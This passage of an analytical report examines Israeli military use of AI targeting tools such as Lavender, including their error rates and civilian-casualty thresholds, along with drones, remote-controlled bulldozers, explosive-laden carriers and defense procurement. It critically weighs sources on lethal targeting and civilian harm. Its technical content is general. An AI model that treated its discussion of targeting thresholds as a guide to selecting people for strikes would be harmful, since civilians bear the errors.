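The sample came from people Lavender had already marked, so the 90 percent figure is the share of marks that were correct, known as precision. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked by mistake.

Precision is different from the share of all militants that a system finds. The gap between them can be wide when militants are a small part of the population, as an invented example shows. Take 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. A classifier finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else:

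fighters flagged = 90% of 30,000 = 27,000

others flagged = 1% of 970,000 = 9,700

share of flags that are right = 27,000 ÷ 36,700 = about 74%

The classifier wrongly flags only one civilian in a hundred, but civilians so outnumber fighters that this produces thousands of false flags, more than a quarter of the total. For 90 percent of its flags to be correct while it finds the same 27,000 fighters, it could flag no more than 3,000 civilians, or about three in every thousand.

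The choice of cutoff matters as much as the quality of the software. The next table keeps the same population and changes only the rating at which the system flags a person. All the error rates are invented.

| Cutoff | Fighters found | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 970 | 95% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 27,000 | 9,700 | 74% |
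| Loose | 97% | 5% | 29,100 | 48,500 | 37.5% |

Moving from the middle cutoff to the loose one adds 2,100 fighters and 38,800 civilians, or more than 18 civilians for each extra fighter. A precision figure measured at one cutoff therefore does not apply at a lower one. This matters because an officer in Abraham's investigation recalled a day when they ran out of people with high enough ratings, so they attacked at a lower threshold.

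A quick check that the target is male would not help much, because every man flagged by mistake would pass. In the middle case, if half of the wrongly flagged civilians were women, the check would remove 4,850 people and raise the share of correct flags to about 85 percent. A system trained on data about male fighters would probably flag far fewer women, so the improvement would be smaller.

Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defense workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. If the officers checking the sample counted police from the Hamas-run government as correct results, the 90 percent figure would overstate the share of marked people who were fighters.

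### The IDF's account of the same systems

The IDF immediately denied the main claim, saying in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It called the programs information-management tools for analysts.

The IDF published a longer account that June and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It describes Gospel as a tool that combines data and suggests physical objects for an analyst to examine. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects information about members of armed groups, and denies that Lavender is a list of people the military may attack. The IDF says its rules do not allow analysts to rely on either tool alone to identify a target.

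Despite the denials, both sides say that the software combined intelligence on large numbers of people and that a person approved each target. They disagree on what Lavender's output was and how carefully people checked it. A database that only connects records would not need to rate people from 1 to 100. In its account, the IDF does not mention ratings or "Where's Daddy?", or say how long a review takes.

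Much of the IDF's text also describes what its rules require, while Abraham's sources described what officers did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if officers departed from the rules, or if the rules were looser then. In a reply to The New York Times, the IDF acknowledged that the fighting after 7 October had required it to adjust its operational regulations immediately. That passage mainly concerned close combat with Hamas fighters, so it does not confirm a change in how analysts used Lavender.

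The IDF argues, reasonably, that such tools can prevent mistakes. An analyst with a good database may notice that a phone changed hands last month, which an analyst working from a single intercepted call would miss. But the analyst needs time to look, and the software can also make a hurried review seem sufficient.

### What later reporting changed

In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The report, based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, is the best support for Abraham's account of civilian casualties, and its figure matches the highest his sources gave for strikes on junior militants. It does not provide evidence about Lavender's error rate, which still rests mainly on Abraham's 2024 investigation.

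Abraham returned to the subject in "NAZA", a documentary he directed with Rachel Szor. The title is Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage. The film premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026, two days after Zamir announced the branch. Abraham and Szor (2026) wrote in *‘NAZA’* that they had interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers.

One of them recalled that 20 expected civilian deaths "became a benchmark" and that the most he remembered for one target was 500, according to The National (2026). In *The language of extermination*, Kampmark (2026) reports another witness's account that the military hacked a 12-year-old girl's phone to learn when her father would come home, and that the strike then killed her. That case shows that officers could use surveillance to strike a family home without any automated ranking.

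The film adds many witnesses, but it is not fully independent of the earlier investigation. Abraham worked on both, and he and Szor had already published some of the testimony in articles.

The IDF gave several replies that are hard to reconcile. On 11 September, the IDF spokesperson said nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served in the military. On 24 September, a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that all the interviewees had served in the first and had no access to the others, according to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026). To know this, the military must have identified the witnesses or inferred their jobs from what they said.

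If the official was right, the witnesses would know little about a commander's final decision but could speak reliably about how analysts used Lavender, since that happens early in the process. Abraham and Szor dispute the official's account, saying that some of the soldiers estimated civilian deaths and approved bombings.

By 1 October, the IDF had denied claims that it approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, let AI select targets and ignored the results of strikes (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). The figure of 500 comes from one anonymous witness, and neither side has released a document that would settle the dispute.

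No one disputes that the casualty estimates exist. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, an article by The Media Line, noted that Abraham's own 2024 investigation described such an estimate as a condition for bombing. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, gave an example of how an estimate could save lives. If a bomb hits a building from one side, the blast may reach the house next door, but if it hits from another, the blast may reach only open ground. Software can compare the options quickly. The benefit is real, but it depends on knowing who is in the building.

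Defense sources also said that officers had rejected hundreds of proposed targets because of the expected civilian harm or the possible presence of hostages, according to Ynet's *IDF*. This is some evidence that the later reviews had an effect, but the rejection rate can't be calculated without the total number of targets proposed.

#### Did AI make the bombing possible?

Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, argues more broadly in his November 2026 essay for +972 that AI made up for a shortage of approved targets. He adds that a person's signature on each strike reveals little when officers can approve thousands of targets in seconds. As evidence of the shortage, he cites a newspaper account of a cabinet discussion about 48 hours into the war. According to that account, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and Herzi Halevi,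 then chief of staff, answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

The numbers partly support Ben Daniel's claim. Attacking 15,000 targets in 35 days means attacking about 430 a day, or one every three and a half minutes. Analysts would struggle to research that many from scratch by hand. But Israel had spent years building lists of targets in Gaza, brought in reservists, and accepted higher civilian losses. Ben Daniel does not separate the effect of software from that of these other factors.

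A United Nations analysis found about 193,000 damaged or destroyed buildings by July 2025. Much of the damage required no target list, because Israeli engineers demolished many buildings from the ground. AI probably raised the number of people and places the IDF could attack from the air, but the evidence does not show by how much.

His point about approval is stronger because it doesn't depend on that number. People can genuinely review each strike and still do little to reduce the total number of strikes if the limits are loose and the supply of proposed targets is nearly endless.

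### Cloud services and the break with Microsoft

Systems like these need a great deal of storage and computing power, and the IDF has bought some of this capacity from American companies. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Military Intelligence's Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the Israeli Defense Ministry but kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The decision showed that a company could withdraw a service from the military during a war, though it was not evidence that the stored calls had led to particular strikes.

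The IDF's plans for its AI division, Bina, reduce that risk. In December 2025, about ten weeks after Microsoft's decision, Globes reported that the division would send more work to Google and Amazon servers in Israel and less to Microsoft and Oracle. It would also use a lot of open-source software so it could change suppliers easily.

Microsoft's decision may have hastened the move but did not start it. The move follows Nimbus, a government cloud program the Finance Ministry had set up four years earlier. Google and Amazon are also American companies and could face pressure from employees or governments. Open-source models on the army's own computers offer more protection because the developer cannot switch them off.

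### Military language models

In March 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was building a language model from intercepted Arabic conversations. A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and can then summarize documents or answer questions. Most commercial models had learned from written Arabic, which differs greatly from the dialects people speak on the phone.

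Such a model could change the first step of finding targets. Instead of searching for a name or keyword, an analyst could ask which people in a neighborhood had complained about soldiers or discussed moving weapons. The model could also mistake a joke for a plan, or miss the word "not" in a dialect it handles badly. If its summary goes into a database, another program may later treat the error as fact, and an officer with 20 seconds to review a target is unlikely to listen to the original call.

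Bina's models have a wider range of uses. Globes reported that the military had trained models on data about combat, logistics and personnel. The models could, for example, summarize conversations on a radio network or assemble an account of an incident within minutes. The IDF doubled the electricity it used for AI, an increase that Globes put at nearly 4 megawatts. This is far less than large companies use in the data centers where they train their leading models, so the division probably adapts existing models more often than it builds its own.

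Bina also wants to turn video into text. Lt. Col. N., an officer in the division, told The Jerusalem Post that he wanted to search masses of footage rather than video from a single camera. He had in mind material like the videos that filled social media on 7 October while commanders were still trying to work out where the attackers were. Software might detect that many people in one town sounded distressed and warn a headquarters. An error could send troops to the wrong place, but people would soon discover it, whereas a mistaken entry in a target file can go unnoticed until after a strike.

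### Iran and Lebanon

Israel's wars with Iran required intelligence on a similar scale to the war in Gaza. Israel struck Iran about 4,000 times in June 2025 and about 18,000 times in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Inteligence Chief Shlomi Binder's crusade to block Iran from getting nukes*. IDF intelligence teams supplied the information for well over 90 percent of those strikes. These figures don't measure how much of the targeting work software did.

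The Associated Press reported in June 2025 that an Israeli intelligence officer who helped choose targets for the first of the two wars had described using AI to sort through large amounts of data quickly. The work had begun in October 2024, about eight months before the first strike.

That preparation makes Iran different from Gaza. A missile base or nuclear plant is large and doesn't move, so analysts can study it for years. The base-rate problem is also smaller because few ordinary buildings look like one. The problem returns when the target is a person, and Israel also killed Iranian commanders and scientists in their homes. But analysts can spend much longer checking each name on a short list of senior officials than on a list of 37,000 suspected junior militants.

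Less is known about the IDF's use of AI in Lebanon. An Italian news summary, Zazoom's *Come Israele usa l’intelligenza artificiale per colpire il Libano* (2026), describes the military using it to analyze data, follow movements and plan operations, but does not name any system or give error rates.

Press TV's *Israeli command system identified 850,000 targets during Gaza and Lebanon wars* (2026) attributes the 850,000 figure to Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms manufacturer. Press TV is Iranian state media, and Elbit has a commercial interest in promoting its products. Even if the number is accurate, it probably counts every detection the system placed on a map, including repeated sightings of the same vehicle. It cannot be compared with the 15,000 targets the IDF said it had attacked in Gaza.

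AI also helps the IDF defend against attacks from both countries. Lt. Col. N. described an algorithm that helps identify and intercept incoming threats in real time. There is less time to act than in Gaza, because a rocket from Lebanon can land within a minute. The consequences of an error also differ from those in Gaza, since a false alarm usually wastes an interceptor and a missed rocket may kill people on the ground. N. developed the algorithm in the communications directorate with the air force's help, so building it did not require a separate service for AI.

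## Drones, ground robots and unmanned vessels

In Swan's summary, the branch is meant to cover robots in the air, on land and at sea. Israeli forces have used small drones and driverless ground vehicles heavily in Gaza and Lebanon, but there is much less public evidence about unmanned vessels. Most accounts of these robots come from the army, the Defense Ministry or the manufacturers, who often credit them with saving soldiers' lives but rarely give figures. Soldiers steered most of the ground vehicles that reporters have described in detail.

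### Small drones and swarms

Field units use small drones to scan alleys and tunnel shafts before troops go in, according to i24NEWS's *IDF 2.0* (2026). The article is enthusiastic but gives no figures on how often the drones found anything or how many were lost.

Other small drones carry explosives. Calcalist's *Robots of war*, published about ten and a half months into the Gaza war, describes the Maoz, which weighs about 3 kg, carries a charge of about 400 grams and has a range of several hundred meters in a built-up area. It can follow a target quietly, then dive at about 70 km/h on command and explode. At that speed it covers 100 meters in about five seconds, so an operator who notices a child near the target has very little time to call off the attack, if the design allows that. The evidence that infantry used the Maoz widely comes from its retired designer, whose son served in Gaza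 as a reservist.

A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and divide up the work with little human direction, so a group in which each drone has its own pilot does not count. The summary line of an i24NEWS article mentions swarms in alleyways, but the article itself describes only scouting drones. In December 2025 Yaron Sarig, head of the Defense Ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration, listed swarms among the systems used in the war, according to the ministry. He did not say how many drones worked together or what they did. His remark is some evidence that the IDF has used swarms, but little evidence of how independently they operated.

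### Bulldozers and armored carriers

The best-documented ground robot is the Panda, a 50-ton armored D9 bulldozer that trained personnel can control from afar, with nobody in the cab. The IDF presented it a month before the war in *Innovation on the Modern Battlefield* (2023). The army sends bulldozers into new areas first to clear the way, normally with an operator and a commander aboard. Anti-tank missiles hit several of these crews early in the war, and the IDF responded by using many more Pandas, according to Israel Hayom's *Inside the IDF's robotic arsenal* (2024). Pandas open routes, build earth barriers and dig up bombs buried under roads.

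Reports differ on how much the Panda does by itself. When the IDF announced its first use in combat, Ynet described each machine as autonomous and working "without human involvement". *Israel's unmanned bulldozers breaking ground in Gaza war* (Eglash, 2025) reported that people operated such vehicles and that future versions could be autonomous. Eglash's account is closer to the IDF's own description.

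In September 2026 the manufacturer's head of the Panda project told Ynet that an operator can steer the bulldozer with a tablet and a game controller, or assign it a task such as driving between two points or building a barrier to set dimensions. This is good evidence of what the current model can do, but it does not show how often soldiers in Gaza let it work autonomously. Ynet noted that remotely operated vehicles still generally need one operator each.

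The other main vehicle is the M113, an American armored personnel carrier from the 1960s. Its armor is too thin for modern combat, so the army had put thousands in storage. The early evidence that some were driving without crews was weak. In July 2024 an Israeli reservist told The National that wrecked M113s in Gaza City had probably been empty, and Janes noted M113s with remotely operated weapons and unusual extra antennas. By August, Calcalist was reporting that the army was operating only a few remotely, typically to bring food and ammunition to forward units.

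At the December 2025 conference, Sarig showed video of several unmanned M113s opening a route, according to Breaking Defense's *Israeli official says Gaza conflict was 'first robotics war'*. It is unclear from the video whether the vehicles steered themselves or soldiers steered them remotely. Smaller ground robots delivered supplies. An executive at Israel Aerospace Industries, which converts the bulldozers, has spoken of "fully robotic combat missions", including clearing paths and laying bridges, but the phrase may mean only that no one was aboard the vehicles. In November 2026, Israel National News carried footage of the IDF's robotics unit in which soldiers were still using joysticks and screens.

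The Jerusalem Post reported that month that the IDF had also mentioned using remote-controlled vehicles to ram enemy forces. The article did not describe a case of this.

### Robots for tunnels and buildings

Tunnel robots are much smaller. Calcalist describes two from the company Roboteam that IDF units used in Gaza. The MTGR is a light ground robot that climbs stairs and films in every direction. The Rooster is a drone inside a metal cage, which lets it roll along the floor where it cannot hover. It can also warn of toxic gas and work with other Roosters. Soldiers control such robots with a touchscreen or joystick while watching live video.

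These robots were already in use in 2024, so the IDF's more recent discussion of robots for tunnels and booby-trapped homes probably concerned newer models or wider use. Calcalist does not report how many tunnels the robots searched or how often they missed a bomb.

### Vessels

Little has been published about unmanned vessels in Israel's recent wars. In Walla's August 2026 report and Zamir's September speech, robots at sea were still only planned. Sarig spoke of keeping Israel's advantage at sea, but the examples he gave were drones and ground robots. The navy may well have used unmanned vessels in secret, particularly under water, but public evidence suggests that the branch has less experience to build on at sea than in the air or on land.

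A vessel on the surface can use radio, satellite navigation and cameras, much as a ground vehicle does. An underwater vessel can't use radio or satellite navigation and gets little use from cameras, so its engineering is quite different.

### How an unmanned vehicle finds its way

A ground robot crossing a kilometer of damaged streets without a driver first needs to sense its surroundings. Cameras record color and texture, while radar and laser scanners measure distance. Software then sorts the measurements into categories such as road, wall and person.

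Sarig, whose name The Jerusalem Post spells Sherig, described software that learns what a normal environment looks like and marks whatever departs from it. He said this was hard to do beside tanks and armored carriers, because their noise and vibration hide faint signals. The software's model of a normal street may also be out of date if bombing changed the street last week. It could then flag every new heap of concrete, or learn to ignore heaps that hide someone.

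The robot also has to know where it is. A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out and a more elaborate transmitter can imitate them. Without them, the robot can estimate its position from its speed and direction, but small errors add up:

sideways error = distance traveled × sin(error in direction)

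If a robot's compass is wrong by one degree, the robot will be about 17 meters off course after a kilometer, which could put it on the wrong side of a block. It can correct itself by matching buildings to a stored map, unless the buildings have collapsed. Sarig said Israel's systems could work without GPS, though he did not say how accurately.

Route-planning software commonly divides the map into small squares, gives each a penalty, and picks the route with the lowest total. For example, a robot might have to choose between a 300-meter road and a 150-meter shortcut across rubble. If the penalty is 1 point per meter of road and 3 per meter of rubble, the road totals 300 points and the shortcut 450, so the robot takes the road. If a drone then reports a possible bomb on the road and the planner adds 200 points, the road totals 500 and the robot takes the shortcut. The designers choose these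 penalties in advance, so the route partly reflects how they weighed delay against danger.

Groups of robots also have to divide up tasks. One common method is an auction, in which each robot calculates how long a task would take it and the lowest bid wins. Here two drones have to search two buildings:

| | Minutes to reach building 1 | Minutes to reach building 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 1 | 2 |
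| Drone B | 2 | 6 |

A simple auction accepts the lowest bid, so drone A gets building 1. Drone B is left with building 2, and the group needs six minutes to reach both. If the drones swapped buildings, they would need only two minutes. Software that compares whole plans would find the swap, but it needs every drone's bids, which increases radio traffic. If the radio fails partway through, both drones may search the same building, or no drone may search the building assigned to one that has crashed.

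Machines from different manufacturers can share tasks only if they exchange data in the same format. Sarig said his office had yet to achieve its goal of a shared protocol for the air force, navy and ground forces. The military would therefore have had difficulty at the time running a group of, say, air force drones and army bulldozers that divided up its own work.

### Where it fails

Some autonomy can help in each of these conditions, but never completely.

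| Condition | What goes wrong | What onboard software can do | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or jammed radio link | The driver loses video and control | Stop, turn back or finish the task | Nobody can correct a mistake |
| Jammed satellite navigation | The position is missing or false | Estimate movement and match landmarks | Errors grow with distance |
| Rubble | Tracks slip and maps are out of date | Measure the ground and plan again | Telling firm ground from a covered hole |
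| Tunnels | Earth and concrete block radio and satellites | Build a map from the walls | A stuck robot cannot call for help |
| Water | Radio fades within a short distance | Use sound, or surface to transmit | Sound is slow, and surfacing can reveal the vessel |

Sound travels at about 1,500 meters a second in seawater, so an acoustic command takes two seconds to reach a vessel 3 kilometers away, and the reply takes another two. Sound also carries far too little data for good live video over that distance. Without a cable, an operator therefore cannot steer an underwater vessel by camera the way a pilot flies a drone, and the vessel has to make more of its own decisions than a Panda does.

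Long-distance demonstrations on land are less demanding than they look. Eglash watched a bulldozer in central Israel respond to an operator at an exhibition in Alabama, but no enemy was trying to jam the link at the test site.

In October 2026, a remote-controlled IDF armored carrier malfunctioned during a mission near the village of Ras al-Bayada in southern Lebanon, and soldiers could no longer control it. It kept going until it came close to a Lebanese army post, according to Israel National News, which cited the broadcaster Kan. The IDF decided to destroy the carrier from the air, but its aircraft attacked a manned Lebanese army vehicle by mistake. Kan reported no casualties or damage. The IDF spokesperson said the military was investigating the incident and that its operations there were directed only at Hezbollah.

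The public account does not identify the fault. If the radio alone had failed, a rule to stop after a few seconds without a signal should have halted the carrier. Either it had no such rule or something else broke, perhaps the brakes or the onboard computer. The misidentification from the air was a separate and more dangerous error. Both failures involved a vehicle that was supposed to be under a person's direct control.

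### The "first robotics war"

Sarig called the fighting since October 2023 "the first robotics war" and said Israel had deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems". The ministry's text does not define an autonomous system or break down the total by type. The total could include small drones that soldiers fly by hand, and it is unclear whether a single-use explosive drone counts the same as a bulldozer that works for a year. Breaking Defense quoted the figure but wrote "thousands of unmanned systems" in its own summary, which is more cautious about both the number of systems and their autonomy.

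Sarig said Israel had collected tens of thousands of hours of data from drone operations and thousands of hours from ground robots. If these hours came from the machines he counted, the average is probably no more than a few hours per machine. That would fit a total made up largely of small, short-lived drones, with ground robots as a minority. This is weak evidence, because Israel may have recorded only a fraction of the missions.

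No published breakdown shows how many of the systems were only remote-controlled. Accounts by Eglash, Calcalist and the IDF all suggest that the heavy ground vehicles normally were. The share is harder to guess for small drones, because many models hold their position or fly home by themselves but need a person to choose a target.

The word "first" is also debatable. An Israeli military official told Eglash that the army had used robotic tools in very small numbers for more than a decade and was now using them in large-scale warfare. Two outside experts in the same article, Andrew Fox and John Spencer, thought Israel was probably the first to use such machinery in an active war. But in the Second World War the German army blew up tanks and bunkers with the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle that a soldier steered through a cable, and Ukraine and Russia were fighting with huge numbers of drones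 before October 2023. It is more plausible that no army had used remotely driven bulldozers and armored carriers on this scale.

#### Did the robots save lives?

The robotic vehicles very probably saved some lives. The head of the Panda project said bulldozers had come back with their driver compartments completely destroyed by direct hits. The IDF estimated that robotic carriers had neutralized thousands of explosive charges in Gaza, according to JNS's *IDF deploys robotic APCs ahead of Gaza City offensive*. Neither claim included a count of casualties avoided, and Sarig did not give one either.

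Counting the people spared by robots would be difficult, because commanders use robots for missions they would not give to soldiers. A security official told Calcalist that commanders now simply send a machine to do tasks they would once have "thought ten times" about. If an enemy destroyed ten Pandas, but commanders would have sent two-person crews on only four of those missions, the robots would have spared eight people from being hit, not twenty. Some of those eight might have survived the hit anyway.

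The IDF could better estimate the robots' effect by comparing deaths, injuries and time taken in similar route-clearing missions with and without them. It may have done so privately, but the public evidence is mainly examples. The Jerusalem Post quoted a developer in Sarig's office who said the best praise from soldiers was "Xs", meaning militants killed. That also doesn't measure how often the software was right.

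Sarig acknowledged that "there are also errors" and said the wisdom lay in "preparing both the operator and the machine" to handle them. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't indicate how common errors are. Operators also need preparation for two opposite problems. They may ignore a real alarm after seeing many false ones, or stop checking the software after seeing it succeed for weeks.

### Explosive carriers in Gaza

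The most serious documented harm involves one of the simplest machines, the old M113 armored personnel carrier. Israeli forces packed M113s with explosives, drove them by remote control into Gaza's streets and blew them up. A report on ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, dates the first use to Jabalia in May 2024 and alleges that many civilians died. By June 2025 using the carriers this way was standard procedure, and officers said in September that their use had tripled, according to The Jerusalem Post.

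Reuters investigated the use of explosive-laden vehicles in two Gaza City districts, Tel al-Hawa and Sabra, in the six weeks before the October 2025 ceasefire. Three military experts estimated that each vehicle carried 1 to 3 tonnes of explosives (Reuters, in Malay Mail, 2026). Two of them thought the blast could approach that of a 2,000-pound bomb, Israel's largest air-dropped bomb. Such a blast could bring down a building of several stories and throw pieces of the vehicle hundreds of meters.

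Hesham Badawi, a resident, said an explosion on 14 September destroyed his five-story home and left 42 members of his family, including him, homeless. He said he had received no warning, although Reuters found that in most cases residents had fled after Israeli warnings. Reuters could not verify all of his account or establish what the target was, but two of its experts confirmed the wreckage of at least two exploded carriers at sites in the city. Another resident told al-Hajjar and Fayyad that a blast had thrown him off his mattress as he slept (*Genocide by remote control*).

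The total damage is much less certain. Satellite images showed about 650 buildings destroyed in the two districts and nearby areas during those weeks. Ramy Abdu, head of the human rights group Euro-Med, told The National (2025) that one vehicle could destroy six or seven houses. At that rate, about a hundred vehicles could have destroyed all 650 buildings. Gaza's Civil Defence said the army had detonated hundreds of them across the city since August, as many as 20 a day. The carriers could have caused much of the destruction, but Israel was also using air strikes and bulldozers there, and Reuters could not determine what had destroyed most of the buildings.

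Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Hamas had placed explosives in "just about every single building" in evacuated areas, and that the blasts set off these traps before soldiers arrived. Hamas denied booby-trapping buildings. The IDF told Reuters that it used such equipment only for "essential operational purposes" and chose munitions to limit harm to civilians. It did not answer questions about the number of carriers or provide the evidence Reuters requested of how Hamas had used the buildings.

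An Israeli security source told Reuters that use of the carrier grew partly because the United States had restricted deliveries of heavy bombs and D9 bulldozers. Soldiers described the carrier to an Israeli journalist as "the cheaper alternative" to an air strike, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israeli soldiers report on the systematic deliberate flattening of structures across Gaza*. Booby traps may still have been a real danger, but these explanations make it less likely that traps were the only reason for every explosion.

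Critics object mainly to the scale. Ajith Sunghay, who heads the UN human rights office for the Palestinian territories, told Reuters that the possibility of traps in some buildings could not justify mass destruction. Abdu accused Israeli forces of failing to check that homes were empty. Better autonomy would not address either criticism, since people chose where to send the carriers and when to detonate them. A camera on the vehicle shows the street but cannot show whether anyone is sheltering upstairs.

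### Drone incidents in Lebanon

Drones have also harmed people who were not their stated targets. On 28 August 2025, an explosion near Naqoura in southern Lebanon killed two Lebanese soldiers and wounded two others. According to UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon, the Lebanese army said the soldiers had been inspecting a fallen Israeli drone. Ynet's *Israel apologizes after 2 Lebanese troops killed by drone blast near border* reported that the IDF apologized and said it had been attacking an engineering vehicle that was restoring Hezbollah positions, but a technical malfunction made the munition fall without exploding. The two accounts would be consistent if the drone was itself the munition, as the Maoz is. Either way, a failed attack killed people later, and that risk grows with the number of explosive drones an army uses.

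Five days later Israeli drones dropped four grenades close to peacekeepers who were clearing roadblocks near the border, according to UNMAS's *Lebanon*. UNIFIL reported another grenade near one of its patrols on 26 October, followed by tank fire.

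## How companies' products reach the troops

News searches on 6 December 2026 found no contract that the Defense Ministry or a company had linked to the new branch. The closest connections are promotional. On 9 September, the day after Zamir's speech in Haifa, the Elbit company FUSE presented AI-based combat systems that could let one operator control a swarm of drones and robots, NEWSru.co.il reported. The next day, Walla ran an article titled "The autonomous revolution: Elbit and the new branch in the IDF", whose summary described an operational concept but did not mention a purchase. Elbit must have been developing these systems well before the announcement, so the timing is poor evidence of an order.

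The branch will probably get its first robots from companies that already supply the army. It will buy them through the Defense Ministry and MAFAT, the ministry's research arm, unless Zamir obtains separate purchasing powers for the branch.

### From a soldier's request to a mass purchase

Officials have described parts of this route in speeches and interviews. Their accounts suggest five steps.

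| Step | What happens | Wartime change | Published time or sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Soldiers tell developers what they need | Some come to the ministry straight from the field | None |
| Trial | MAFAT and the IDF test competing products | Some trials take place on the border | Over 100 anti-drone products by mid-August 2026 |
| First order | The ministry signs a supply contract | Young companies receive some large orders | About $330 million to startups in half a year |
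| Correction | Soldiers report faults and the company fixes them | Combat exposes faults quickly | None |
| Mass purchase | The ministry orders enough for many units | It aims for industrial-scale production earlier | Varies widely |

Officers and soldiers sit with developers at the ministry's AI and Autonomy Administration and comment on products. One experienced company commander wanted real-time data from all forces without using the radio, and "an operational WhatsApp" on his phone, according to The Jerusalem Post. Before a firm can build such an app, someone has to decide which networks the app will use and what happens if the enemy captures a phone.

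The office then finds suppliers through tenders, where companies bid to meet a stated requirement, or open calls, where they propose ideas. It has about 100 employees and works with dozens of startups, mainly in robotics. The Post did not name the startups or give the value of their orders.

Trials limit how many companies' products reach the troops. Col. Yishai Kohn, who heads planning and economics at MAFAT, said it could not take on 200 drone companies, according to Elmas's *Israeli defense-tech startups attract $1b in investment* (2025), a Globes article. Besides having limited money, MAFAT has to persuade combat units to use new equipment, and those units have little time to learn and test it.

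The IDF has run more than 100 tests in its search for a defense against Hezbollah's fiber-optic drones. If it ran them all after MAFAT's public call in April 2026, it tested nearly one product a day, though several teams may have worked at once.

After a successful trial, MAFAT sometimes gives a startup a large supply order, which Kohn called "a calculated risk". The company can use the order to raise money from investors and expand. MAFAT takes no shares in return, though the state may lose money if the product fails.

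The best available figure for the whole route comes from Eitan Mandel, head of the defense division of the Manufacturers Association of Israel. He said that before October 2023, Israeli companies took about two years on average to turn an identified need into a delivered product, compared with eight to ten years in the United States. Some Israeli companies now take weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli defense-tech investment set to nearly triple to $1 billion in 2026*.

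Mandel represents the industry, and the article did not list the products that took weeks. The fastest cases were probably changes to existing products. A company can send out new drone software in weeks, but a new armored vehicle would take much longer.

The AI and Autonomy Administration wants to move from "boutique products" to equipment for all maneuvering units, The Post reported. Buying at that scale requires factories, spare parts and steady funding. The administration created a senior forum that checks schedules, budgets and operational requirements every quarter, because some expensive earlier projects had failed in practice.

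### Elbit's December 2024 contracts

Three large companies dominate the Israeli arms industry: the publicly traded Elbit Systems and the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael. All three have factories and export departments that most startups lack. Israel's big arms companies had record order backlogs by June 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Israel’s defense exports reach record $19 billion in 2025* (2026).

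Few purchases of the kind of machines the branch might use are documented. One is a set of contracts with Elbit worth about $40 million, which the Israel Ministry of Defense announced on 3 December 2024 in *Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems* (2024). Zamir, then the ministry's director general, signed them. The contracts covered intelligence drones that could operate in swarms, larger mission drones for combat units, small attack drones for use in cities, and communications for unmanned systems.

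Lappin's *Israel orders Elbit UAVs for ground forces*, published by Janes, noted that the ministry did not identify the drone models. Rozouvan's *Israel's Ministry of Defense creates AI and Autonomy Administration*, also published by Janes, said the purchase probably included small drones that use Legion-X, Elbit's software for autonomous missions. The ministry also gave no quantities, so the price of one drone is unknown.

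MAFAT, the ground forces and Elbit had developed the systems together. Joint development gives soldiers a say in the design before the army commits to a large order. But MAFAT may then have to judge a product it helped create, and competitors start at a disadvantage. Brig. Gen. Yehuda Almakias, then head of research and development at MAFAT, said the ministry had placed many other wartime orders with large companies and startups. Haim Delmar of Elbit, which sells the robots, said such contracts showed growing confidence in them.

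Less than two weeks later, *Israel MoD Orders Communication Systems from Elbit Systems worth $130M* (2024) reported a second set of contracts, covering thousands of radios, satellite equipment, data links for autonomous platforms and regional maintenance centers. Elbit can therefore sell the army a drone, its radio link and some of the repairs. Buying all of these from one company is convenient, but it makes it harder for the army to change suppliers.

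Other orders show how small the drone contracts were. The table converts shekels at the rate the ministry used in August 2026.

| Order | Period or date | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Elbit, ammunition from a new Israeli factory | July 2024 | $340 million |
| Elbit, communications | December 2024 | $130 million |
| Elbit, drones and autonomous systems | December 2024 | $40 million |
| All defense startups together | First half of 2026 | $330 million |
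| Elbit, artillery training for 15 years | November 2026 | $200 million |

The ammunition deal was worth slightly more than six months of orders to all defense startups combined. The ammunition figure comes from the Israel Ministry of Defense (2024), and the NIS 600 million figure for the training contract comes from Globes.

### How much goes to startups

Startup orders doubled in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and the number of defense-tech companies overseen by the Israel Ministry of Defense had reached 322, according to the ministry's *Israel MOD Director General Meets Leading Defense-Tech and Startup CEOs on Strategy* (2026). An equal split would have given each company about $1 million in orders, but a few probably received much more and many received nothing.

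Elmas wrote in December 2025 that more than 130 startups had joined the war effort, about half of them in autonomy and AI. That figure covers companies that contributed to the war, while the later figure of 322 covers those under ministry oversight, so the difference between them doesn't measure the sector's growth over those eight months.

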